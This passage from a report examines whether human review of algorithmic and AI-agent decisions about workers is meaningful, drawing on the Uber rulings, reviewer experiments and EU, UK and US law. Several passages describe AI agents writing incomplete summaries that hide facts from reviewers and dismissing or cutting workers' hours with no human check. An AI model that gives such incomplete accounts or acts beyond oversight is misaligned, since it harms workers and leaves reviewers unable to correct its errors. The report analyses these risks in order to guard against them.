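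The interview made the difference for the fourth driver. It does not prove that Uber was right about that driver, and the court did not have to decide whether any of the four had committed fraud. But a reviewer who reads only the software's output learns little beyond its result, while an interview can add information the software lacked, such as why a trip took a strange route.

Uber also argued that explaining its fraud checks would reveal trade secrets and help people get round them, but the court held that this could not justify withholding everything. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the judgments, Metikoš (2023) notes that the companies had to disclose the factors they used and roughly how much weight each one carried. He criticises the court for limiting this right to fully automated decisions, since an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person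 formally makes. The limit also gives employers an incentive to add a human reviewer, because they may then owe workers less explanation, even though workers still need an explanation to contest a bad decision.

Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "meaningful human review". It added that the rulings concerned a few drivers it deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

### The penalty and the fine

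Uber did not give two of the drivers the information the court had ordered. According to the union's account, ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the company sent more details about its human review but nothing meaningful about the software's part in the decision. In October 2023 the district court held that Uber owed €584,000, or €4,000 a day for 146 days, and that the daily penalty would continue until it complied. The judge wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" about its business model. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) confirms the sums.

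A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events from 2018 to 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention", so the case did not depend on the quality of any human review.

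Uber disputes the finding on permanent deactivations. It told Reuters that it had never automated them and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said that low ratings had led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. The authority found that Uber has since stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final decision on the fine.

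Even if Uber is right about the permanent cases, a driver who is suspended temporarily and cleared by a reviewer after a week has still lost a week's income. Human review before a suspension takes effect would prevent that loss, while review afterwards can only limit it.

### What reviewers do in experiments

The Amsterdam judgments show that a company can have reviewers without being able to prove that they do anything. Experiments can measure how often a reviewer who does look at a case corrects the software, which the judgments cannot show. The main experiments concern hiring, lending and general office work, and there seems to be no comparable one on dismissals.

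*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that discriminated by gender, and others with advice from one that the researchers had programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination when the advice was discriminatory. Their choices were less biased with the fair system, though their own prejudices still had some effect.

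In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. They also lacked guidance on when to override a recommendation. So at least some of the failure came from how they understood the job, which an employer could change.

*No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 paper by Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington, reports a hiring experiment with 528 people recruited online. Participants chose among applicants for 16 kinds of job, with equally qualified white and non-white men on each shortlist. When they had no AI advice, or neutral advice, they chose the two groups at about equal rates. When the simulated AI strongly favoured one group, they followed its advice in up to 90% of cases. Some followed biased advice even when they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

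Any single choice in that experiment is hard to fault, because picking the recommended applicant is reasonable when two are equally good. The bias appears only across many choices. People who review dismissals could face the same problem. Suppose software flags night-shift workers twice as often as day-shift workers for the same conduct. A reviewer who examines one night worker's file may find real misconduct, approve the dismissal and never learn that a day worker would have kept the job. Finding this kind of error requires statistics on the whole workforce, which a case-by-case reviewer doesn't have.

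Ordinary mistakes should be easier to catch, because a reviewer can find them in the document itself. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a test of this that the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) ran in 2026 with more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals. They all assessed the same workplace document, which contained several errors. The researchers told one group that a human employee had written it, another that an AI tool had, and a third that a named AI "employee" had.

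The third group found fewer errors. Its members also took less responsibility for mistakes, blaming the AI instead, and were more likely to ask a colleague to recheck the work. Rogelberg doesn't say how many fewer errors they found, so the effect could be modest. The task was general office work with nobody's job at stake, and reviewers may be more careful with a dismissal. Still, the experiment changed only the description of the author. Nearly a third of the managers BCG surveyed said their firms presented AI as a teammate or employee, and an agent with a name and the title of manager closely fits that description.

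Extra reviewers would not necessarily help, either. If the first person passes a doubtful case to a second, and the second assumes the first has checked it, both can approve the case without anyone having examined it.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In his 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies on how public bodies should supervise their algorithms. Drawing on earlier research, he argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect.

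He then argued that the requirement itself can legitimise a flawed system. An agency that would have trouble defending an unreliable algorithm can say that a person will make the final decision. This gives the public a false sense of security. When the algorithm causes harm, the blame tends to fall more on the front-line employee who accepted its output than on the officials who bought it or the company that built it.

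Green wrote about governments, but the first Uber ruling fits his argument fairly well. Uber's description of human review was enough for it to win, so the drivers lost their claim to an explanation. Green's point about blame needs some adjustment because reviewers in BCG's experiment shifted responsibility onto the AI. An employer could blame the reviewer while the reviewer blames the software, leaving a dismissed worker struggling to find anyone who accepts responsibility.

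Defenders of human review can reply that it fails when employers set it up badly. BDK Advokati concludes from the appeal judgment that the reviewer must be competent, have the authority to change the decision and consider all the relevant data, and that the worker must have a real chance to respond first. The earlier cases give this reply some support. Stephen Normandin's appeal needed a reviewer who would give weight to the locked gates. Ibrahim Diallo's director knew he should still be working but lacked the power to stop the guards. In Washington State, drivers have a union to present their evidence and a panel with the power to decide. Most of the drivers the union represented got their deactivations overturned. Many of those cases ended in settlements, but they still show that decisions a platform treated as final can change when someone outside the company takes them up.

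Green and his critics can agree that a well-equipped reviewer catches mistakes and that many reviewers are badly equipped. They still disagree about how much credit an employer should get for simply having a reviewer. The evidence favours Green, since Uber's procedure sounded convincing until a court asked for proof that it worked. He wants institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm. The Joint Research Centre's results also suggest that employers should fix a discriminatory system before they hire people to watch it, because the fair system reduced bias and the human overseers did not.

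### A calculation with false alarms

Much depends on the reviewer, as this invented example shows. A company has 10,000 workers, of whom 100 (1%) have falsified their hours. Its software flags 90% of the guilty workers and 2% of the innocent ones.

correct flags = 100 × 90% = 90

wrong flags = 9,900 × 2% = 198

The software classifies 97.9% of the workforce correctly, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure. Yet 198 of the 288 people it flags (69%) are innocent, because innocent workers are so numerous that a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high detection rate among the guilty. A reviewer who has heard that the software is 98% accurate may well assume that a flagged worker is almost certainly guilty, when the odds are better than two to one that the worker is innocent.

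If the company dismisses everyone whose flag is upheld, the number of innocent people who lose their jobs depends on how many wrong flags the reviewers reverse. The last column is calculated as if the reviewers uphold every correct flag.

| Wrong flags reversed | Innocent workers dismissed | Reversals as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | 198 | 0% |
| 10% | about 178 | 7% |
| 80% | about 40 | 55% |

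In all three rows, the company can say that a person approved every dismissal. But reviewers who reverse 10% of the wrong flags save about 20 people from dismissal, while those who reverse 80% save about 158.

At 20 minutes per case, reviewing all 288 takes 96 hours, or 12 eight-hour days. If that is enough time to reverse 80% of the wrong flags, the review takes about 36 minutes of staff time for each innocent person the company keeps. That seems small compared with the harm of a wrongful dismissal. But 20 minutes might not be enough to interview someone and check the answer, and at an hour per case the review would take 288 hours. A manager under pressure to save time could spend two minutes on each file and still sign all 288 in under ten hours.

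Careful reviewers also clear some guilty workers by mistake. If they clear 10% of them, nine people who falsified their hours will keep their jobs. An employer has to weigh those nine against the 158 innocent people whom the same reviewers saved.

The same numbers can be applied to Uber's rule that two employees must agree. If each reviewer independently reverses 10% of wrong flags, 81% survive both reviews and about 160 innocent workers still lose their jobs. If two careful reviewers each reverse 80%, only about eight do. Both results assume that the second reviewer makes a fresh judgement. If both reviewers read the same misleading summary, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second review will prevent few additional errors.

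The company could also improve the software. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would leave about 20 wrong flags before any human review, fewer than remain in the table after one careful reviewer's checks. That is another reason to take Green's advice and examine the system first.

### What a real review needs

The cases and experiments suggest several conditions under which a review can correct errors. The table below lists signs of these conditions that an employer, court or union could look for.

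| Condition | Sign that the review is real | Sign of rubber-stamping |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from outside the software | The file holds the original records and the worker's account | The file holds only a score or a summary |
| A hearing before the decision takes effect | The worker knows the specific allegation and has answered it | The first message announces a final decision |
| Competence | Reviewers know the work and the software's common errors | Nobody can say what training they have |
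| Authority | Reviewers can reject a flag, choose a lighter penalty and stop the action | Reviewers must ask the system's owner before they disagree |
| Time | Time per case rises when the facts are complicated | Approvals arrive seconds apart or in large batches |
| Independence | Reviewers answer to someone who did not propose the action | The person who asked for the action also approves it |

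AI agents make the first condition harder to meet. An agent that recommends a dismissal can also write the summary that the reviewer reads, and it may leave out whatever it forgot or misread. When Luna overlooked the earlier warnings, the omission favoured the worker. A similar omission could harm a worker by hiding an approved leave request or a call about a locked gate, and a busy manager who saw only the summary would have no reason to look for it. Reviewers therefore need access to the underlying records, and ideally they would open them before reading the recommendation.

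Reversal rates are useful but easy to misread. In the example, good reviewers would reverse 55% of all flags, so a rate of 7% would be alarming. With the improved software, equally good reviewers would reverse only about 14%, because most of the remaining flags would be correct. A low rate can therefore mean either that the software is accurate or that nobody is checking it. A long review time is also weak evidence of careful review, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. If an employer turned either figure into a target, reviewers could meet it without examining anything more closely.

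A better test is to mix in cases whose answers the employer already knows. The employer could take 50 old flags that later proved wrong, change the names and add them to the reviewers' ordinary work, with safeguards to keep any decisions on them out of real records. Reviewers are probably doing their job if they reverse 40 of the 50, but not if they reverse only five. Each test case needs to include evidence that a careful person could find, such as a call log or a doctor's note, or the results will depend on luck.

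Case-by-case review stops being practical when decisions are small and very frequent. According to TaxiPoint, the Amsterdam appeal court treated Uber's pricing as a series of decisions that together determine a driver's income. A foundation linked to the drivers' campaign has since brought a collective action alleging that Uber unlawfully sets pay and allocates rides without human intervention (WIE International, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*). Binns and colleagues studied 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers. Checking each trip for one minute would take 25,000 hours. People can't realistically review every fare, but they can review the pricing rule, a sample of its results and the complaints.

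Dismissals are rare enough for someone to examine each one, and a company that does so will accumulate evidence of it: interview notes, reasons that differ from case to case, and examples of workers who kept their jobs because a reviewer disagreed with the software. The appeal court found much the same kinds of evidence missing from Uber's defence.

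## What does European law require before an automated decision takes effect?

The GDPR, the law at issue in the Amsterdam cases, has covered employers of every kind since 2018. Two newer EU laws go further in some respects. The Platform Work Directive protects people who work through apps, and the AI Act will regulate many of the AI systems that employers use to manage staff.

None of the three gives an ordinary employee a general right to a hearing before a decision takes effect. The GDPR forbids some automated decisions and gives workers rights over others, but workers can mostly use those rights only after the decision takes effect. The directive is stricter about timing, although most EU countries missed the deadline for putting it into national law.

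### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 that this right works as a ban, so an employer can be in breach even if the worker has not objected.

Under 2018 joint guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a decision is still "solely" automated if someone routinely applies the software's output with no real influence on the result. For the decision to fall outside the rule, the person involved needs the authority and competence to change it and should consider all the relevant data.

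A dismissal has legal effects because it ends a contract. For other decisions, the guidelines consider how strongly the decision affects someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes the person from something. A short suspension can count as significant. Sterling reported for Reuters that Uber's software suspended some drivers after it detected signs of, for example, needless detours to raise the fare. CNIL explains that these suspensions were significant because a driver with a blocked account can't accept rides or earn money.

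Sending someone home half an hour early probably isn't a significant decision, even if a year of early finishes costs that person hundreds of euros. A court could consider the early finishes together, as the Amsterdam appeal court did with Uber's pricing, but a worker can't count on that.

An employer may automate a significant decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the worker, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the worker explicitly consents. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse them. The contract exception is also narrow. A platform that has to offer thousands of deliveries within seconds can reasonably argue that it needs automation, but an office manager with ten staff could make the decision without it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the contract exception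 so that it could apply even where a person could have made the decision, which would remove much of the argument against using it in offices.

When an employer relies on necessity or consent, the worker can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. None of this has to happen before the decision takes effect. The GDPR gives employers up to a month to respond to a request, and up to three months in complicated cases, so someone wrongly suspended on 1 March could still be waiting in April with no grounds to complain about the delay.

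The exceptions are narrower still for sensitive data, such as information about health or union membership. An employer whose software counts sick days towards a dismissal would need the worker's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

### When a score is already the decision

An employer can also act on a score calculated by a vendor, and each can then say the other is responsible for the decision. The Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. There is no equivalent ruling about employment yet.

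A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions, which would mean that Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA.

The court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to start, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The EU court also worried about a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain the bank's decision and the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Houston's teachers faced much the same gap, since the district acted on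 scores calculated with equations that only the vendor knew.

The reasoning should also apply to a vendor that rates workers for an employer. It is less certain to apply when an employer runs the software itself, because the worker then has only one company to ask and the gap in protection is smaller. But a recommendation to dismiss someone seems closer to a decision than a credit score does, and it would be odd if an employer had more freedom with its own software than with a vendor's.

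The court did not define "strongly". If a manager follows 97 of an agent's 100 recommendations, a court can't decide the legal question from that figure alone and would probably want the kind of evidence Uber lacked in Amsterdam.

### What an explanation has to contain

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough.

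The court held that she was entitled to learn which of her personal data the company had used and how, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a long description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The judges suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. A warehouse worker, for example, might learn that two fewer late arrivals would have kept her score above the level for a warning. She could then check whether the system had counted a day of approved leave as lateness.

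If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law can't automatically deny the explanation whenever a company makes this claim. These rules give people considerably more protection against trade secret claims than the Houston teachers had.

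In practice, though, the right mostly depends on Article 22, so a worker may lose it once a manager has genuinely considered the case. The worker can still ask for a copy of their personal data.

### A stricter rule for platforms

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), closes much of this gap for people who work through apps. Its rules on algorithms also protect the genuinely self-employed. These rules apply to systems that "take or support" decisions, so a platform can't avoid them by adding a human reviewer.

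Article 7 limits the data that the software may use. It bans platforms from processing data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, and from collecting data when a worker is not working or offering to work. Platforms also can't use data to predict whether someone will join a union, or to infer their health, religion or ethnic origin. The article bans identifying a worker by comparing their face with a database of other people's faces. It doesn't seem to ban comparing a worker's selfie with their own stored photograph, so checks like the one that rejected Pa Edrissa Manjang can probably continue.

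Under Article 8, platforms must assess the data protection risks of these systems, ask workers for their views and give the assessment to workers' representatives. Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers, by their first working day, which kinds of decisions the software takes or supports, its main criteria, how much each one counts, and the possible grounds for closing an account. With this information, Deliveroo's couriers in Bologna would have known how much missed sessions counted, and probably that their reasons for missing them made no difference.

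The same article gives workers the right to transfer the data their work generates, including ratings, directly to someone else. Platforms must provide free tools for this. Washington's drivers had no such tool, and their union's staff used to photograph their earnings on a phone.

Article 10 requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other equally harmful decision. The rule covers temporary suspensions and has no exception for consent or necessity. A platform that suspects fraud can still act quickly if someone is on duty to make the decision.

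Evidence from Texas suggests why it matters whether a decision is reviewed before it takes effect. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey in which nearly a third of platform workers said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared, but only after losing access to paid work. However, workers can't always tell whether an algorithm was responsible, and Human Rights Watch campaigns on the issue.

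The weak point of the rule is that Article 10 doesn't define what taking a decision involves. It requires the staff who oversee the system to have competence, training and the authority to override it, and it protects them from dismissal for doing so. But their task is to supervise and evaluate the system, and they need not be the people who decide each case. A platform could perhaps comply on paper by having an employee approve suspensions in batches. The duties in Article 11 make this riskier:

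| Stage | What the platform owes the worker under Article 11 |
|---|---|
| By the day a suspension or termination takes effect | Written reasons |
| Whenever the worker asks about a decision | An explanation without undue delay, and a contact person with authority to discuss the facts |
| Within two weeks of a request for review | A precise written reply that gives grounds |
| If the decision infringed the worker's rights | Correction within two weeks of the decision, or compensation if correction is impossible |

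Someone who approved 40 suspensions without reading them would have trouble writing 40 precise replies. An agent could write the replies instead, but that may create another problem. The deadlines for replying and for correcting a decision also don't fit together well. If a courier asks for a review ten days after losing an account, the platform has until day 24 to reply, but any correction was due by day 14.

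A platform must also give written reasons when it refuses to pay for completed work. Workers have weaker protection over ordinary pricing. Software can still set the fare for each trip without human involvement, as long as the platform discloses the main criteria and explains a decision when a worker asks.

Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 on data protection matters, with fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Courts can also order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential evidence. The directive exempts some businesses, such as those that mainly let people rent out property or resell goods. *EU Platform Work Directive*, Parekh and Bell's guide for a law firm that represents employers, says the directive could cover other businesses that don't think of themselves as platforms.

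### Four countries out of 27

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to an EUobserver article (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*) and a Hungarian report based on it (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three of these, all but Lithuania.

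Haász adds that about ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli found eight countries with no draft law, including Germany and Denmark. France was drafting one, but its labour minister had admitted that the law would be late.

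The delay matters because a directive does not bind private companies until a country has put it into national law. Courts in late countries must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a driver in Berlin can't rely directly on Article 10 against Uber, though the driver can still use the GDPR. Late countries also risk fines. Simet and Bacciarelli point out that the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for being late with its whistleblower law. On deadline day, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

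Germany shows that the EU's Platform Work Directive can be difficult to implement. The directive requires platforms to consult workers' representatives about their algorithms. In German workplaces, staff are usually represented by an elected works council, but Parekh and Bell report that the Federal Labour Court ruled in January 2026 that a delivery area run purely through an app can't have its own. Germany therefore has to decide who would represent these workers. Subcontracting creates another problem. The directive requires equal protection for people hired through intermediaries, but a courier may not know whether the platform or the subcontractor ended the work. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a proposal from the Bundesrat, the upper house, to make food delivery platforms employ couriers directly.

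### The AI Act and its delayed duties

For most employees, including office and shop workers, the AI Act of 2024 is the more important of the newer laws. Its high-risk category includes AI systems intended to make decisions about the terms of work, promotion or termination, to allocate tasks according to someone's behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance.

A system on this list falls outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception could cover an agent that does nothing more than turn a manager's typed request into a job change. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, so an agent that ranks staff by performance would remain high-risk.

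The provider, usually the vendor, has the heavier duties under the AI Act. It must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, and design the system to record events and allow human oversight. It must also assess whether the system complies with the Act before putting it on the market. The employer, which the Act calls a deployer, must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and inform workers and their representatives before using the system.

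An employer can become a provider without meaning to. If a company uses a general-purpose AI model not sold for personnel work to recommend dismissals, the company has changed the model's intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties. This is a realistic risk with AI agents, because a manager can assign one this task in a sentence.

The Act requires that people can oversee the system, but it does not require a person to decide, nor does it forbid automated dismissal. Its main addition for a dismissed worker is a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when a decision based on the output of a high-risk system seriously affects someone, even if a manager made the final choice. The right would largely meet Metikoš's objection to the Amsterdam rulings.

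Workers can't use that right yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package to simplify digital law, and Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed to move the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027. A separate ban on AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

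The Act does not apply to programs that only carry out rules written by people, because its definition of AI excludes them. It would almost certainly not apply to the contract system that dismissed Ibrahim Diallo.

### Should the rules cover every worker?

In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for all workers. Parliament wanted people to make decisions on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, changes in pay and discipline. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory body that includes employers and unions, adopted an opinion on AI and algorithmic management in March 2026.

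The Commission plans to include a chapter on the subject in a broader proposal called the Quality Jobs Act, according to *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026), which supports such a law. The paper reports that the Commission had not published the text at the end of November 2026, but that the responsible vice-president, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped to have it adopted in early December. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in 2021, and countries had until December 2026 to apply it. At the same pace, rules for all workers proposed in December 2026 would take effect around the end of 2031.

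Unions argue that privacy law was never meant to regulate working conditions. Labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano agree, arguing that a system can comply with the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. They want employers to assess risks before they introduce a system, guarantee independent human review and remain responsible for software they buy. They also want unions to bargain over a system's design, because workers have little influence if they hear about it only shortly before installation. Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, fears that the political climate will weaken the reforms, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026).

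Employers' groups, including the largest, BusinessEurope, answer that the GDPR, the AI Act and existing employment law already cover the risks. They argue that more rules would add costs, especially for smaller firms, and that the EU should see how the AI Act works before adding to it. Parekh and Bell describe even platforms' existing duty to consult workers as onerous, and note that Ireland has few structures for such consultation.

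The employers have a fair point that a new law could easily duplicate existing duties. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a company that evaluates staff with AI will have to train overseers, inform workers and explain decisions. The point is weaker for schedules, because the AI Act doesn't cover rule-based programs and a single lost shift may be too minor for the GDPR's Article 22. It also doesn't apply to timing, since neither law requires an employer to hear an ordinary employee before a decision takes effect.

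The limited evidence gives some support to both sides. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October 2026 survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized companies in the EU already used AI or algorithmic management, so a new law would affect many firms without a legal department. They also cite an OECD experiment in which consultation with workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. The experiment covered only three firms in Germany, where consultation is already normal, so it is weak evidence about Ireland.

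Some countries already have their own rules. Parekh and Bell note that Spain requires employers to disclose how their algorithms work. Although this duty was introduced in a law about delivery riders, it applies to any employer that uses algorithms or AI in employment decisions.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with the new rules taking effect in February 2026. An employer may now generally automate a significant decision without fitting one of the three exceptions, as long as it tells the worker about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

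The Act defines the key term more clearly than the GDPR does. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. That definition should cover obvious rubber-stamping. An employer that rubber-stamps decisions has usually broken a ban in the EU, but in Britain it may now only have to provide the safeguards, which can come after the decision. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. British courts may consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings but don't have to follow them.

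Employment law still protects British employees from unfair dismissal. Once an employee has worked somewhere for two years, the employer needs a fair reason and a reasonable procedure to dismiss them. This qualifying period will fall to six months in January 2027. If an agent dismissed a long-serving employee without a hearing, the employer could face an unfair dismissal claim even if the dismissal complied with the data rules. Many couriers and drivers lack this protection because they don't count as employees.

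### A clerk and a courier

An invented case shows how these rules apply together. Lena processes about 500 invoices a week for an insurer in Cologne. She works 40 hours a week and earns €3,500 a month. An AI agent that plans staffing predicts less work in spring and cuts her hours to 32 from the following Monday, which lowers her monthly pay to €2,800. No manager reviews the change.

The agent took this decision alone, and €700 a month is surely significant. Lena has not consented, and the necessity exception looks weak because a manager could easily have made the decision. The cut therefore probably breaches Article 22. It also breaches German employment law, under which an employer normally can't reduce contractual hours without the employee's agreement or a formal notice. But neither law stops the payroll system from paying her less at the end of the month, so she has to notice the change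 and object.

Three weeks later the agent recommends dismissing her because she has processed only 400 invoices a week, against a target of 480. She still processes 12.5 an hour, but the target assumes a 40-hour week. Her manager reads the summary, which doesn't mention her reduced hours, and approves the dismissal.

Whether Article 22 covers the dismissal now depends on how much thought the manager gave it. If he routinely approves what the agent proposes, Lena has a good argument, based on the guidelines and the SCHUFA ruling, that the software made the decision. She could then demand an explanation, which might expose the mistake by showing that 80 more invoices a week would have saved her job. If he considered the case carefully but was misled, she probably loses that right, even though the error is the same. The AI Act's right to an explanation would help her in either case, but not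 before December 2027.

National law gives her more protection before the dismissal takes effect. German law requires notice of dismissal on paper with a handwritten signature, so an agent can't validly send it by email. If the insurer has a works council, it must hear the council's views before giving notice, or the dismissal is void. These rules are much older than AI agents, and other EU countries have different ones.

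The same thing happens to Giulia, who delivers food in Turin. The platform's software cuts the hours she can book from 40 to 32 and then recommends closing her account. Italy met the directive's deadline, so she has the rights it grants.

| | Lena, office employee in Germany | Giulia, platform courier in Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Can software cut the hours alone? | Probably not, because the loss is significant and no exception fits | Not if the cut restricts her account or is equally harmful |
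| Can software end the work alone? | Only under an exception in Article 22, and German formalities prevent it in practice | No |
| Is an explanation due if a person really decided? | Not under the GDPR, but under the AI Act from December 2027 | Yes, with written reasons by the day it takes effect |
| How soon must the employer or platform answer a challenge? | Usually within a month under the GDPR | Within two weeks |
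| Is there protection against unfair dismissal? | Yes, under German employment law | Only if she counts as an employee |

Giulia has stronger protection than Lena against an automated decision. The platform must give her written reasons no later than the day she loses her account, and they should mention the missed target. But Lena has stronger protection against dismissal, because a labour court can examine whether her employer was justified. If Giulia is genuinely self-employed, the platform may be free to end her contract for a reason that no court would accept in Lena's case, as long as a person takes the decision and gives the reason in writing.

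## What does the law require in the United States and elsewhere?

Many employees in Germany can ask a labour court whether their employer had a good enough reason to dismiss them. Most private-sector employees in the United States can't, because they work "at will", which means that either they or their employer may end the job at any time, without notice and without giving a reason. Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause for dismissal once a probation period is over.

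This old rule matters more for automated dismissals than any American law on AI. If an employer needs no reason to dismiss someone, it usually makes no legal difference that the software's reason was wrong. A dismissed worker has to find some other law that the employer broke.

### An arbitrary dismissal that breaks no law

Marcus, an invented worker, packs orders at a private warehouse in Ohio. The company expects 90 parcels an hour. Marcus packs 95, but the scanner at his station misses one in ten, so the system records about 86. An AI agent runs the weekly staffing review and dismisses everyone below 90. It marks his record as terminated on Sunday night, and on Monday his badge doesn't open the door. Nobody at the company has looked at his case, although anyone who checked the scanner's fault log would have found the mistake in a minute.

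This is very probably lawful, though most people would call it arbitrary. The company has to pay Marcus for the hours he worked, and he can apply for unemployment benefits. But he has no general right to a reason, a hearing or a correction. He would be in the same position if a supervisor had misread the figure.

The answer changes if the facts bring in another area of law:

| Added fact | Possible claim |
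|---|---|
| His output fell because he took medical leave that federal law protects | Interference with leave |
| The target removes far more workers over 40 than younger ones | Age discrimination |
| He and his colleagues had been asking together for lower targets | Retaliation for collective action |
| The company didn't pay him for time spent restarting the scanner | Unpaid wages, though not his job back |
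| His contract, or in some states the staff handbook, promises a warning first | Breach of contract |
| A union contract requires just cause for dismissal | A grievance that an arbitrator can decide |

Of these, only the union contract would directly require the company to defend its figure of 86, and only about 6% of US private-sector workers belong to a union. Many public employees also have constitutional protection, which the Houston teachers relied on.

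Under the theory of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for discrimination without intending it, if a neutral-looking rule harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. The theory suits decisions made by software, which has no motive to prove. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles job discrimination complaints, to stop using it when they enforce civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Workers can still bring such claims themselves, but they need statistics about their colleagues, which one dismissed packer won't have.

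### State rules, mostly from 2027

Three states have gone further. By December 2026 employers had to comply with only one of the four sets of rules in this table, the Illinois law.

| | Illinois HB 3773 | California privacy rules | Colorado SB 26-189 | California SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions covered | Most employment decisions, including discipline and dismissal | Work allocation, pay, promotion, demotion, suspension, dismissal | Employment decisions, including promotion, pay and performance management | Discipline and dismissal |
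| Notice | That the employer uses AI for such decisions | Before the software is used | Disclosure, and an explanation after a bad outcome | With the decision |
| Human review | None required | The rules apply only if no person is properly involved | After a bad outcome | Before the decision, if software was the main basis |
| What a worker can do | Complain of discrimination | Opt out or, if the employer prefers, appeal to a person | Correct data and obtain a review | Ask what data the software used |
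| Compliance date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 |

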